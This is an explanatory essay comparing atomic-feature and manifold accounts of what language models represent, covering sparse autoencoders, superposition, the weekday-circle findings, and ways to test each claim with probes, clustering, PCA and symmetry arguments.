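# Manifolds or atomic features: how to tell which describes what a neural network has learned

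## Directions, dictionaries and curved surfaces: what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. A network such as a large language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms lists of numbers and passes new lists on. Training sets the weights that govern these transformations, and nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers will mean. To find out, researchers have to divide the numbers into parts, and they disagree about what the parts are. Some think each part is an atomic feature, a single direction present to some degree. Others think many parts are manifolds, low-dimensional and often curved sets of points whose shape carries meaning.

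A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of *d* numbers called an activation, where *d* runs from several hundred to several thousand in the models that most of this research uses. Just as two numbers fix a town's place on a map, *d* numbers fix a point in a space of *d* dimensions, where distances and angles work as they do on paper. If a model processes a thousand sentences that each mention Tuesday once, its activations for that word at any one layer form a cloud of a thousand points. Where that cloud lies and what lies near it reflect part of what the model has learned about Tuesday.

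### Features as directions

The natural way to start is to read the axes of the space one at a time, since in many layers each axis is a neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout, but that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Researchers therefore began looking for features along directions that don't line up with the axes. A direction is an arrow of length 1, and how far an activation extends along it is a single number that measures how strongly the feature is present.

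The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents features as directions and combines them by addition, so that an activation is roughly *a*₁*φ*₁ + *a*₂*φ*₂ + …, where each *φ* is a direction and each *a* a strength. The best-known example comes from older word-embedding models, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Another argument for the hypothesis is that most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues suspect that other formats are generally inefficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they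 work for some concepts. The weak version has plenty of support, and the dispute is over the strong one.

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. In a language model *d* is often a few thousand, and the model surely represents more things than that. The superposition hypothesis proposes that the network fits them in by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which causes some interference between them.

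For example, three features can share two dimensions if their arrows point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and reading along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference. Both are negative here, so a ReLU, a common operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes them and leaves the correct answer of 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are present together, each at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves both features at half their correct strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present.

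The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs, so collisions are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have far more room than the plane, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*.

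How well a network can recover features also depends on how it reads them out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse two sparse features stored in one dimension. Any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, though. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own neuron.

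### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few arrows from a large stock, the practical problem is to recover the stock when all one can see is the sums. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, set it out like this. The encoder multiplies an activation *x* by a matrix *W* and applies a ReLU. The output is a code *z* with one entry per atom, none of them negative and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary *D*, whose rows are the atoms, each an arrow of length 1 in activation space. The product *zD* is a weighted sum of atoms, and it should come out close to the original activation: *x* ≈ *zD*. Training adjusts *W* and *D* to make the following quantity small across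 a large collection of activations:

‖*x* − *zD*‖² + *λR*(*z*)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes codes that use too many atoms, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of the code; Barez and colleagues report that values of *k* from 32 to 150 are common. The number of atoms in the dictionary is several times larger than *d*, often in the tens of thousands. Because the code has no negative entries, an atom can only be absent or present to some degree.

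Atoms are given meanings only after training, since this loss doesn't refer to meaning. A person, or nowadays more often a language model, looks through the inputs on which an atom's entry is highest and writes a phrase that covers them, such as "mentions of Tuesday". The phrase depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. When a larger dictionary replaces one broad atom from a smaller dictionary with several narrower ones, researchers call this feature splitting. It can be an improvement. For example, a single atom for the word "bank" may be replaced by one for investment banks and one for river banks. But an atom for weekdays could also split into seven, and then into atoms for Monday mornings and Monday nights, with no obvious place to stop. Such open-ended splitting is one reason to suspect that some atoms are pieces of something larger.

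### Manifolds, and the days of the week

In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Interpretability researchers use the word more loosely. Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, use it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and they admit that the name is "partly hope". The intrinsic dimension of such a structure is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an ambient dimension of 2. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, colours appear to lie on a bowl-shaped surface with an intrinsic dimension of 2 and an ambient dimension of 3.

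A direction is the simplest case, where both numbers are 1. In Bhalla and colleagues' version of the manifold account, an activation is still a sum of a few terms, and each term is a point on some manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

The days of the week illustrate the difference. If a model has one unit-length atom per day, all at right angles to each other, any two days are about 1.41 apart, so Tuesday is no closer to Monday than to Friday. If the days are instead spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, days two apart are at 1.56 and days three apart at 1.95, and Sunday is as close to Monday as it is to Saturday. The midpoint of Monday and Wednesday also means something different in each case. With atoms, it is an activation in which both days are half present, while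 on the circle it is a point inside the ring, in exactly the direction of Tuesday.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions and plotted the activations each group reconstructed. In both models the weekdays appeared in order around a circle, or perhaps a cone, since the radius varies with an overall intensity. But the points formed seven clumps at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, and seven atoms pointing at the corners could produce the same plot. The researchers therefore gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases fell towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next, as one would expect if the model treats the circle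 as continuous. This small test covered only one concept at one layer, but it adds evidence that the plot alone could not provide.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "linear". Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in one sense, because a circle lies in a plane and a plane is a linear object, and as non-linear only in that a single direction cannot represent them. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay that argues for the manifold side, uses "linear" only for the view that each concept is a single direction, with the concept's strength given by length along it. The substantive disagreement is over whether to name and study single atoms, or whether an atom makes sense only as a member of a group. The dispute is not about whether atoms can reproduce a circle, since an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their shape, as Bhalla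 and colleagues acknowledge.

### Where the two ideas come from

Both accounts are older than language models. Barez and colleagues trace the atomic account to neuroscience, where Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that brains represent information with sparse signals. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images down into sums of a few basic patterns and found that the patterns matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. The sparse autoencoder descends from that work, but it breaks down a network's activations instead of images.

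Neuroscientists have argued about whether single cells or whole populations carry information. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with sixteen items, made from four shapes and four colours. A local code gives each item its own cell, such as one for red triangles. A code with four cells for shape and four for colour needs only eight. A binary code can tell all sixteen items apart with four cells, but no cell then means anything by itself. Similarly, in population codes for continuous quantities, each cell responds most strongly to one value and more weakly to its neighbours, so the value can be read only from the cells' joint activity. The manifold account of neural networks takes much from this tradition.

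The two lines of research came together in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues used toy models to show that superposition can happen and proposed sparse coding as a way to undo it. They warned that this would take a massive computation for a large language model. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and obtained atoms that were easier to interpret than neurons. During 2024 other groups scaled the method up to much larger models, including GPT-4, and recovered millions of features.

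Researchers considered curved features throughout. The toy-models paper has an appendix on multidimensional features, and Bricken and colleagues speculated about feature manifolds in the same work that made dictionaries popular. In 2024, Engels and colleagues defined such features and searched for them. By May 2026, when the first posts of Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) appeared, the manifold account had its own research programme, with claims about arithmetic and model steering as well as shape.

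### What depends on the answer

Anyone who claims to understand a model should be able to list its parts, name each one, and give some evidence that the names are right. The choice of what to count as a part affects all three.

A complete list of features matters most to people who worry about safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped it would let researchers say that something is *not* in a model. They cautioned that any model that represents the world will represent deception, so a realistic claim would be that features for deception play no part in some particular computation. Even that claim needs a list in the right units. If a concept is a curve and the list contains thirty scattered points on it, the concept is missing from the list, even though every activation can be rebuilt from the list.

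Labels go wrong in a similar way. Goodfire describe a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An SAE reconstructs this curve using 23 atoms, whose automatic labels include words that begin with "Hor", the token "Horde" in fantasy games, closing tags in XML, and descriptions of the sides of triangles. No label mentions rhyme. The example comes from advocates, who presumably picked a good one, and it is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because 17 of the 23 labels name words or fragments that contain the letters "or". A reader might well guess the theme after seeing those 17 side by side, but would not after meeting them one at a time in a dictionary of tens of thousands.

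No one knows how many concepts behave like this. Engels and colleagues were puzzled to find so few interpretable multidimensional features, and could not say whether their method had missed others or whether few exist.

The appropriate check also depends on the choice of unit. For a single atom, Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. For example, one could delete a Tuesday atom and test whether the model can still answer questions about Tuesday. If it can, the usual interpretation is that the concept has other, redundant atoms. But if the days of the week form a circle, neighbouring atoms may compensate for the missing one, and a more informative experiment is to move the activation a seventh of the way round the circle and see whether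 the model's answer changes from Tuesday to Wednesday.

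## Stating the two claims so that evidence can separate them

An experiment on weekdays can count against the atomic account only if that account rules out some result. The linear representation hypothesis, as usually stated, rules out very little, because the term covers several claims that can be true or false independently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 149 new papers that used the term in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they classify assume the hypothesis to justify using methods such as sparse autoencoders.

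### Four claims that share a name

Suppose a network stores whether a text is about cats. Calling this feature "linear" can mean that it can be read from the activation as a fixed weighted sum of the activation's *d* numbers. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a set of weights fitted to labelled examples. "Linear" can also mean that the network adds the same vector to the activation for every text about cats, whatever else the text is about. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a feature can have one of these properties without the other.

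Suppose the network represents their two example features by adding (1, 0) for cats and (0.6, 0.8) for happiness. These arrows are only 53 degrees apart, so a happy text without cats still has a component of 0.6 along the cat arrow. But a probe with weights (1, −0.75) detects cats without error, because it gives 1 for the cat arrow and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the happiness arrow. The direction a probe uses to read a feature can therefore differ from the direction the network uses to write it.

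Reading features with linear probes also takes more dimensions than storing them as a sum. If up to *k* of *m* possible features are present at once, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough to store them as a sum that some procedure, possibly a complicated one, can decode. If linear probes have to decode them, the number of dimensions needed grows almost with the square of *k*, so doubling *k* nearly quadruples it instead of roughly doubling it.

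Neither property shows how many dimensions a feature has. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and we measure how far each extends in the direction from the center to Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A probe with a threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out only Tuesday, even though the days lie on a circle. The probe would work under either account, so its success is not evidence for one over the other.

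The remaining claim is about scope. Lee and colleagues credit the distinction between the strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) and the weak one (some are) to Lewis Smith's 2024 post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The post also separates the strong version from an assumption that often accompanies it, that a person can understand each atom in isolation. This assumption could fail even in a network made entirely of atoms. For example, an atom might act as a counter inside some internal procedure, and nobody would work out its meaning from the texts that activate it. It takes both the strong version and this assumption to imply that a long enough catalogue of atoms describes the whole model.

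Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that anyone who makes a claim of this kind should also say which changes of coordinates would leave it true. In a simple network, someone could double the first number of every activation and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it without changing the output. The cat arrow would then be (2, 0) and the happiness arrow (1.2, 0.8), 34 degrees apart instead of 53, and the first weight of the cat probe would have to halve. Activations would still be sums of the same features, and each feature would still have one dimension. But claims about angles would no longer hold, nor would the claim that the weekdays form a circle, because the stretch would turn the circle into an ellipse. The weekdays would still form a closed loop in a plane. Researchers who report angles or round shapes therefore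 rely on a particular way of measuring distance, usually without mentioning it.

### Making a claim that can fail

A single clear counterexample refutes the strong version, which is a point in its favour. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues find that most of the literature implicitly relies on the weak version, and they doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis.

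One proposal is to fix four things before asking whether a representation is linear: the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. Changing any of them can change the answer. For example, in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small language model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, the same kind of probe on the same model was right 99 per cent of the time, so the board had been linearly readable all along.

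The dataset matters too. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one set of analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen", but below 30 per cent on a larger set. The layer also matters. Several theorems explain why training should favour linear structure, but they cover only the last layer, and most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

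Their survey also separates the *formation* of a representation from its *use*. A feature is linearly represented at a layer if some matrix *W* and vector *b* exist such that *W*·(activation) + *b* predicts the feature's value across the dataset with an average error below a preset tolerance. This is a claim about formation, which probes can test. The model uses the representation if a specified change to the activation changes the output as the corresponding change in the feature should. Probes can't establish this, because later layers may not use the information a probe finds.

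This standard makes each claim testable, but only for one feature at a time. Because the list of possible features is endless, the standard can't by itself establish whether atoms are the right units for a whole model. It also leaves open how many dimensions a feature can have. The survey lists the weekday circle among the counterexamples to linearity, yet its definition allows the predicted value to be a list of numbers as well as a single number. Under that definition, a feature specified as the day's two coordinates in the plane would be linearly represented.

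### When two numbers make one feature

A feature that takes two numbers to describe may really be two features. To decide whether it is, Engels and colleagues define a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups, *a* and *b*, that satisfy either of two conditions.

The first condition is separation, where *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). The paper's example is the location of a place. If latitude and longitude are independent, which is roughly true, then location is just two separate features. The second condition is mixture, where *a* and *b* are not active at the same time. An example is the breed of a dog, with one axis per breed. A greyhound has the value 1 on the greyhound axis and 0 on all the others, so "breed" is a set of features, only one of which is active at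 a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make it meet either condition.

Days spread around a circle of radius 1 pass this test. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Knowing one coordinate therefore narrows the other to at most two values. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because a circle looks the same from every angle.

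Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define two measures of how close the data come. The separability index is the least information that *a* and *b* carry about each other under any rotation. A low value suggests two independent features. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around zero along some direction. A high value suggests features that are rarely active at the same time. For seven equally common breeds on seven axes, six sevenths of the dogs lie at zero on the greyhound axis. For seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon, no narrow band contains more than two sevenths of the points.

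Irreducibility and curvature are separate properties. Suppose the values of a feature fill a flat disc evenly. A large value on one axis limits the range of values on the other, so the coordinates depend on each other and the feature is irreducible even though it is flat. Conversely, a feature that combined the day of the week with the month of the year might form the surface of a doughnut. That surface is curved, but if day and month vary independently, it splits into two circles, so the feature is reducible.

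An early version of Engels and colleagues' work persuaded Chris Olah that Anthropic's original definition of the hypothesis conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Under the revised definition in his note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a more intense version of a feature is represented by a longer arrow in the same direction.

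A weekday circle can satisfy both addition and scaling. Each point on it lies on a ray from the origin, along which the day stays the same and only the intensity changes, so meaning has to vary with angle. One can think of the circle as a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is special. Olah considers the loss of one-dimensionality minor, since most existing methods would adapt to it. A failure of addition or scaling would be much worse, because it would reopen basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. Such failures do occur in recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind today's language models. Lee and colleagues cite a study of recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion, so that length carries meaning and not just intensity.

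### The definitions side by side

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) states the atomic claim exactly, as Postulate 1. For every input *x*, the activation is *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*). The columns of the matrix *A* are *M* atoms, and the code *z*(*x*) is non-negative, like an SAE's, with at most *K* non-zero entries. For instance, a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon might switch on atoms for tennis, each player and England.

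The matrix *A* must also map different codes to different activations. To ensure this, the length of *Av* must be at least *γ* times the length of *v* for any list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries, where *γ* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The difference between two different codes has at most 2*K* non-zero entries, so *A* cannot send it to zero. The three arrows in the earlier example of superposition fail this condition if *K* is 2, because they can cancel.

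In shared notation, the three claims look like this:

| Claim | An activation equals | Each term is |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic (Peng and colleagues) | Σ *zᵢaᵢ* | a strength *zᵢ* ≥ 0 times a fixed direction *aᵢ* |
| Multidimensional (Engels and colleagues) | Σ *Vᵢfᵢ* | a short list of numbers *fᵢ*, irreducible as a group, which the matrix *Vᵢ* places in its own small subspace |
| Manifold (Bhalla and colleagues) | Σ *fᵢ*(*mᵢ*) | a point *mᵢ* on a manifold, which the map *fᵢ* places in activation space |

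In all three, only a few terms are present for any one input. Bhalla and colleagues call their version an additive mixture of manifolds, and it includes the atomic claim as a special case. It keeps Olah's requirement about addition but not the requirement about scaling. A curve on which doubling the length changes the meaning would fit their formula but would not count as linear for Olah.

Whether a circle of activations refutes Postulate 1 depends on where the circle is centred. The postulate rules out a circle centred on the origin, because opposite points would sum to zero and the condition on *A* doesn't allow any sum of up to 2*K* atoms with positive strengths to vanish. It does allow a circle centred elsewhere. For example, three perpendicular atoms can produce one if their strengths for a day at angle *θ* are 1 + cos *θ*, 1 + cos(*θ* − 120°) and 1 + cos(*θ* + 120°). These strengths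 are never negative, and over the week they trace a perfect circle. At 0 degrees they are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and at 60 degrees they are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

The strengths form a circle because they depend on one another. The three always add up to 3, so any two determine the third. Peng and colleagues' theorem about what dictionaries recover excludes such cases by adding the assumption that atoms active together take on every combination of strengths with at least some minimum frequency. The two accounts therefore differ on whether the strengths vary freely or stay on a curve, which the formula *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*) doesn't settle. Engels and colleagues' separability index tests much the same distinction for a pair of coordinates.

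Both claims are also too easy to satisfy as they stand. Smith, following Leo Gao, points out that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own atom, which would reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it. Smith also gives a less extreme example. If a model represents coloured shapes with three atoms for colour and three for shape, an oversized dictionary might instead learn nine atoms, one for each combination, and miss the structure that the model uses.

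The manifold claim has the same weakness, perhaps more so. Without firm limits on the number of manifolds and their dimensions, one could call the whole cloud of activations a single complicated manifold. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as an idealized case for reasoning and don't claim that real networks satisfy it. A manifold claim about one concept becomes testable once someone predicts the manifold's shape and where new examples should fall on it. Olah suggests testing midnight on Tuesday, which should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday if the representation is continuous. Engels and colleagues ran a test of this kind with phrases about early and late Monday.

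Both accounts could also be incomplete in the same way. Zhang and McCoy (2026) observe in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a plain sum of concepts is the same for the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. They propose that networks bind each item to its position before adding. A sum of manifolds would need a similar mechanism.

### What each claim predicts

For whole models, the sharpest disagreement is about what happens as dictionaries grow. In a comment under the post, Smith noted that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that good enough dictionaries should converge on a set of true features, and knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. In a later review of the post, Smith said that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", but conceded that a purely atomic account, which doesn't claim that people can understand the atoms, was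 easier to defend. Peng and colleagues' theory is such an account, and it makes specific predictions about convergence.

Some results would fit more than one account. Peng and colleagues expect a broad atom to split into narrower ones in medium-sized dictionaries, so splitting alone doesn't favour manifolds. If a small, fixed group of atoms spans a manifold, those atoms might well persist in larger dictionaries, as true atoms would. By Lee and colleagues' standard, both claims could also be right, because they are about different models and different places. Peng and colleagues test their predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, whereas Bhalla and colleagues plot their curves from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B.

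The atomic prediction in the table's last row comes from Smith's strong hypothesis, under which atoms are the units that the model's mechanisms operate on. It does not follow from Postulate 1, which describes only what activations look like, not what later layers do with them.

| | Atomic | Multidimensional | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | Activations lie along one ray, or along several whose strengths vary freely or take turns. | Activations spread over a plane or a larger flat space, and no rotation splits the coordinates into separate features. | Activations follow a particular shape, and in-between meanings lie in between on it. |
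| Dictionaries of growing size | Many atoms from a small dictionary reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts share the atoms that are common in both. Broad atoms that split eventually return alongside the narrower ones. | Many atoms with similar directions crowd into the same small subspace. | Either a small, fixed group of atoms spans the shape, or many atoms cover it in pieces. The pieces can differ from one training run to the next. |
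| The model's computation | Changing the strength of one atom has its own distinct effect on the output. | Later layers use the coordinates together, so changing the answer reliably means replacing the whole group. | Moving an activation along the shape takes the output smoothly through the values in between, while pushing along a single atom tends to leave the shape and work poorly. |

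## Finding a curved structure and checking that it is real

A claim that some concept forms a ring or a curve usually starts with a plot, which researchers can make in two ways. They can pick a concept, write inputs that vary it, and see where the activations fall. Or they can sort the atoms of a sparse autoencoder into groups, without choosing a concept first, and see what each group reconstructs. Both methods then use the same technique to reduce thousands of dimensions to a few that can be plotted. Curves appear fairly easily in such plots, so researchers still need to check that the structure is real.

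### Searching with labels

The flattening technique is principal component analysis, or PCA. It first subtracts the average from a set of activations, so that the cloud is centred on the origin. It then finds the first principal component, the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. This is the arrow *v* of length 1 that makes the sum of (*v*·*x*)² over all the points *x* as large as possible. The second component is the direction of greatest spread among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting each activation by how far it extends along the first two or three components gives the flat picture that keeps the most spread. PCA doesn't use labels, which researchers add afterwards by colouring the points.

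A PCA plot projects the points onto the directions in which they vary most. A projection never bends a straight line, so a curve in the plot means that the points don't lie along a straight line in the full space. But two points that coincide in the plot may be far apart along a component that isn't plotted.

Bhalla and colleagues used PCA to catalogue shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. For most concepts they wrote a template with a gap, such as "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", and filled the gap with many values. They recorded the layer 19 activation at the last token of each prompt as a list of 4,096 numbers.

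| Concept | Inputs | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | about 900 hex codes, which specify colours on a screen | paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Days of the week | 420 prompts that combine a time with a day | circle |
| Years | 199 prompts that name a year | helix |
| Geography | about 4,000 prompts that ask which country some coordinates are in | hierarchical tree |
| Temperature | 150 prompts | line |
| Age | 99 prompts | line |
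| Formality | 1,000 texts from a study of online writing | line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 texts from WikiText, a Wikipedia dataset | line |
| Political bias | texts that GPT-5 produced from an existing dataset | one-dimensional and continuous |

Some of these entries are stronger evidence against the atomic account than others. Five of the nine are one-dimensional and have two ends. A single atom of varying strength would produce roughly a straight line, so only the bends in these five are evidence of anything more. We would also expect a tree if the model had an atom for each continent and another for each country. The circle, the helix and the bowl are harder to explain with one atom each.

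The temperature prompts are better designed than the weekday prompts. They all end in "outside", so the activations at that token differ only because the model has carried information forward from the number. The weekday prompts end in the day itself, so some of the difference between Monday and Tuesday may just be the difference between two words. In every case the researchers chose inputs that vary mainly in one respect, so that respect dominates the leading components. The catalogue therefore shows what shape a concept takes when almost nothing else changes, but not how many concepts have such shapes, because someone had to think of each one first.

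### Searching without labels

Engels and colleagues tried to remove that last limitation by using a dictionary to find the candidates. Suppose a concept forms a circle in some plane. Two atoms could span the plane, but then nearly every point on the circle would need both, and the training penalty discourages using more atoms than necessary. A large dictionary does better by spreading many atoms around the circle and using only a few for each point. These atoms lie in the same plane, so neighbouring ones point in similar directions, and a search for groups of similar atoms should find them. The researchers tested this on artificial data with two circles in separate planes. They trained an SAE with 64 atoms, sorted the atoms into two clusters, and recovered both circles almost exactly.

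On a real model the search has three steps:

1. Sort the atoms into clusters by the cosine of the angle between them, a measure known as cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, run the SAE on a large set of activations, set every atom outside the cluster to zero, and keep what the remaining atoms reconstruct. Skip any activation that uses no atom in the cluster.
3. Apply PCA to the reconstructions, then look at the plots or score them with the separability and mixture indices.

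Both indices apply to a two-dimensional cloud of points *f*. The separability index is

*S* = min *I*(*a*; *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the coordinates after a rotation, and *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. In practice the researchers tried 1,000 angles. At each angle they divided the plane into a grid of 40 by 40 cells, estimated *I* from the share of points in each cell, and kept the lowest value. The mixture index is

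*M* = max *P*(|*v*·*f* + *c*| < *ε* × RMS)

where *v* is a direction, *c* an offset, and RMS the root-mean-square size of *v*·*f* + *c*. With *ε* set to 0.1, it gives the largest share of points that any one thin band can hold. A genuinely two-dimensional feature should have a high *S* and a low *M*.

No particular score separates one feature from two, and Engels and colleagues accept that the degree of reducibility may be subjective. The best band held 64 per cent of the points in one artificial cloud, which they judged to be a likely mixture, and 18 per cent in another, which they judged not to be one. Even a perfect, evenly filled ring scores about 22 per cent, because a band can lie along its edge and catch many points there.

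For GPT-2, they took an existing layer 7 SAE with about 25,000 atoms and divided the atoms into 1,000 clusters. They inspected about 500 of these by eye and found three with circular plots, for weekdays, months and the years of the 20th century. They then scored all 1,000 clusters by *S* × (1 − *M*), averaged over several pairs of components. Weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

This result shows that the indices respond to whatever makes these clusters look circular, but the researchers had found the circles by eye before they scored them. The ranking also depends on how one combines the two numbers. Under another reasonable rule, which uses a cluster's position in two separate rankings, weekdays came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th. Several clusters with no obvious shape or meaning also outranked the weekdays. A high score shows that a cloud can't be split into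 two simpler features, but not that it represents something a person would recognise.

The search in Mistral 7B found even less. The SAE for layer 8 had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering method, so the researchers linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters by hand and found rings for weekdays and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. The weekday cluster persisted under moderate changes to the similarity threshold, but a low threshold merged all the atoms into one cluster and a high one left each atom on its own.

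These low counts may partly reflect the limits of the method. The scores cover only two dimensions at a time, so they could miss a bowl or a sphere. The clustering assumes that atoms for one concept point in similar directions, and Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping atoms that are active together.

### Why activations should form curves

Plots are more convincing if there is some reason to expect the shapes in them, and the relation between similarity and distance can provide one. Suppose all the activations for years have length 1. The squared distance between any two is then 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is their cosine similarity. Suppose also that similarity falls with the gap between years, following exp(−*g*²/200) for a gap of *g* years. Years one apart are then 0.10 apart in activation space, years ten apart are 0.89 apart, and years a century apart are 1.41 apart. Larger gaps barely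 increase the distance, because the similarity is already about zero. But a path from 1900 to 2000 through every year in between takes a hundred steps of 0.10, so it has a length of about 10 and must bend for its ends to be only 1.41 apart.

In this example, distance *along* the curve is proportional to the number of years, while straight-line distance is not. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) study the link between similarity and distance along a manifold in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. Bhalla and colleagues base their formal description of manifolds on several works, including this one.

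Karkada and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations*, connect the shapes with symmetries in the text that models learn from, which may explain why similarity fades so regularly. Bhalla and colleagues cite this connection as their reason for expecting curves wherever a concept varies continuously.

The months of the year show how a symmetry can produce a shape. Let *C*(*i*, *j*) measure how strongly months *i* and *j* are associated in text, for instance by how often they appear near each other. Translation symmetry means that this association depends only on the gap between the months, so January and March are as strongly associated as September and November. Then *C*(*i*, *j*) = *g*(*i* − *j*), where gaps wrap around the year and *g* has the same value whether the gap runs forwards or backwards.

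Now take a wave that completes *k* cycles in a year, with the value cos(30°·*kj*) in month *j*. Replace its value in each month *i* by a sum of the values in all twelve months, each weighted by its association with month *i*. If *δ* is the gap *i* − *j*, the result is

Σ *g*(*δ*) cos(30°·*k*(*i* − *δ*)) = [Σ *g*(*δ*) cos(30°·*kδ*)] × cos(30°·*ki*)

Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but the terms for gaps of *δ* and −*δ* cancel. This leaves the original wave multiplied by the number in square brackets, called *λₖ*. The matching sine wave is multiplied by the same *λₖ*. These waves are the Fourier modes of the cycle, and they are the same for any function *g*.

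Suppose a model places the months so that the dot product of any two activations equals the association between those months. The Fourier modes then give the months' positions along the principal components, and each *λₖ* gives the spread along its component. The mode with *k* = 0 is constant, so subtracting the average removes it. If associations weaken smoothly as the gap between months grows, the slowest remaining wave has the largest *λ*. That wave has a cosine and a sine form with equal spread, so the first two components place month *i* at a fixed multiple of (cos 30°*i*, sin 30°*i*), which puts the twelve months in order on a circle.

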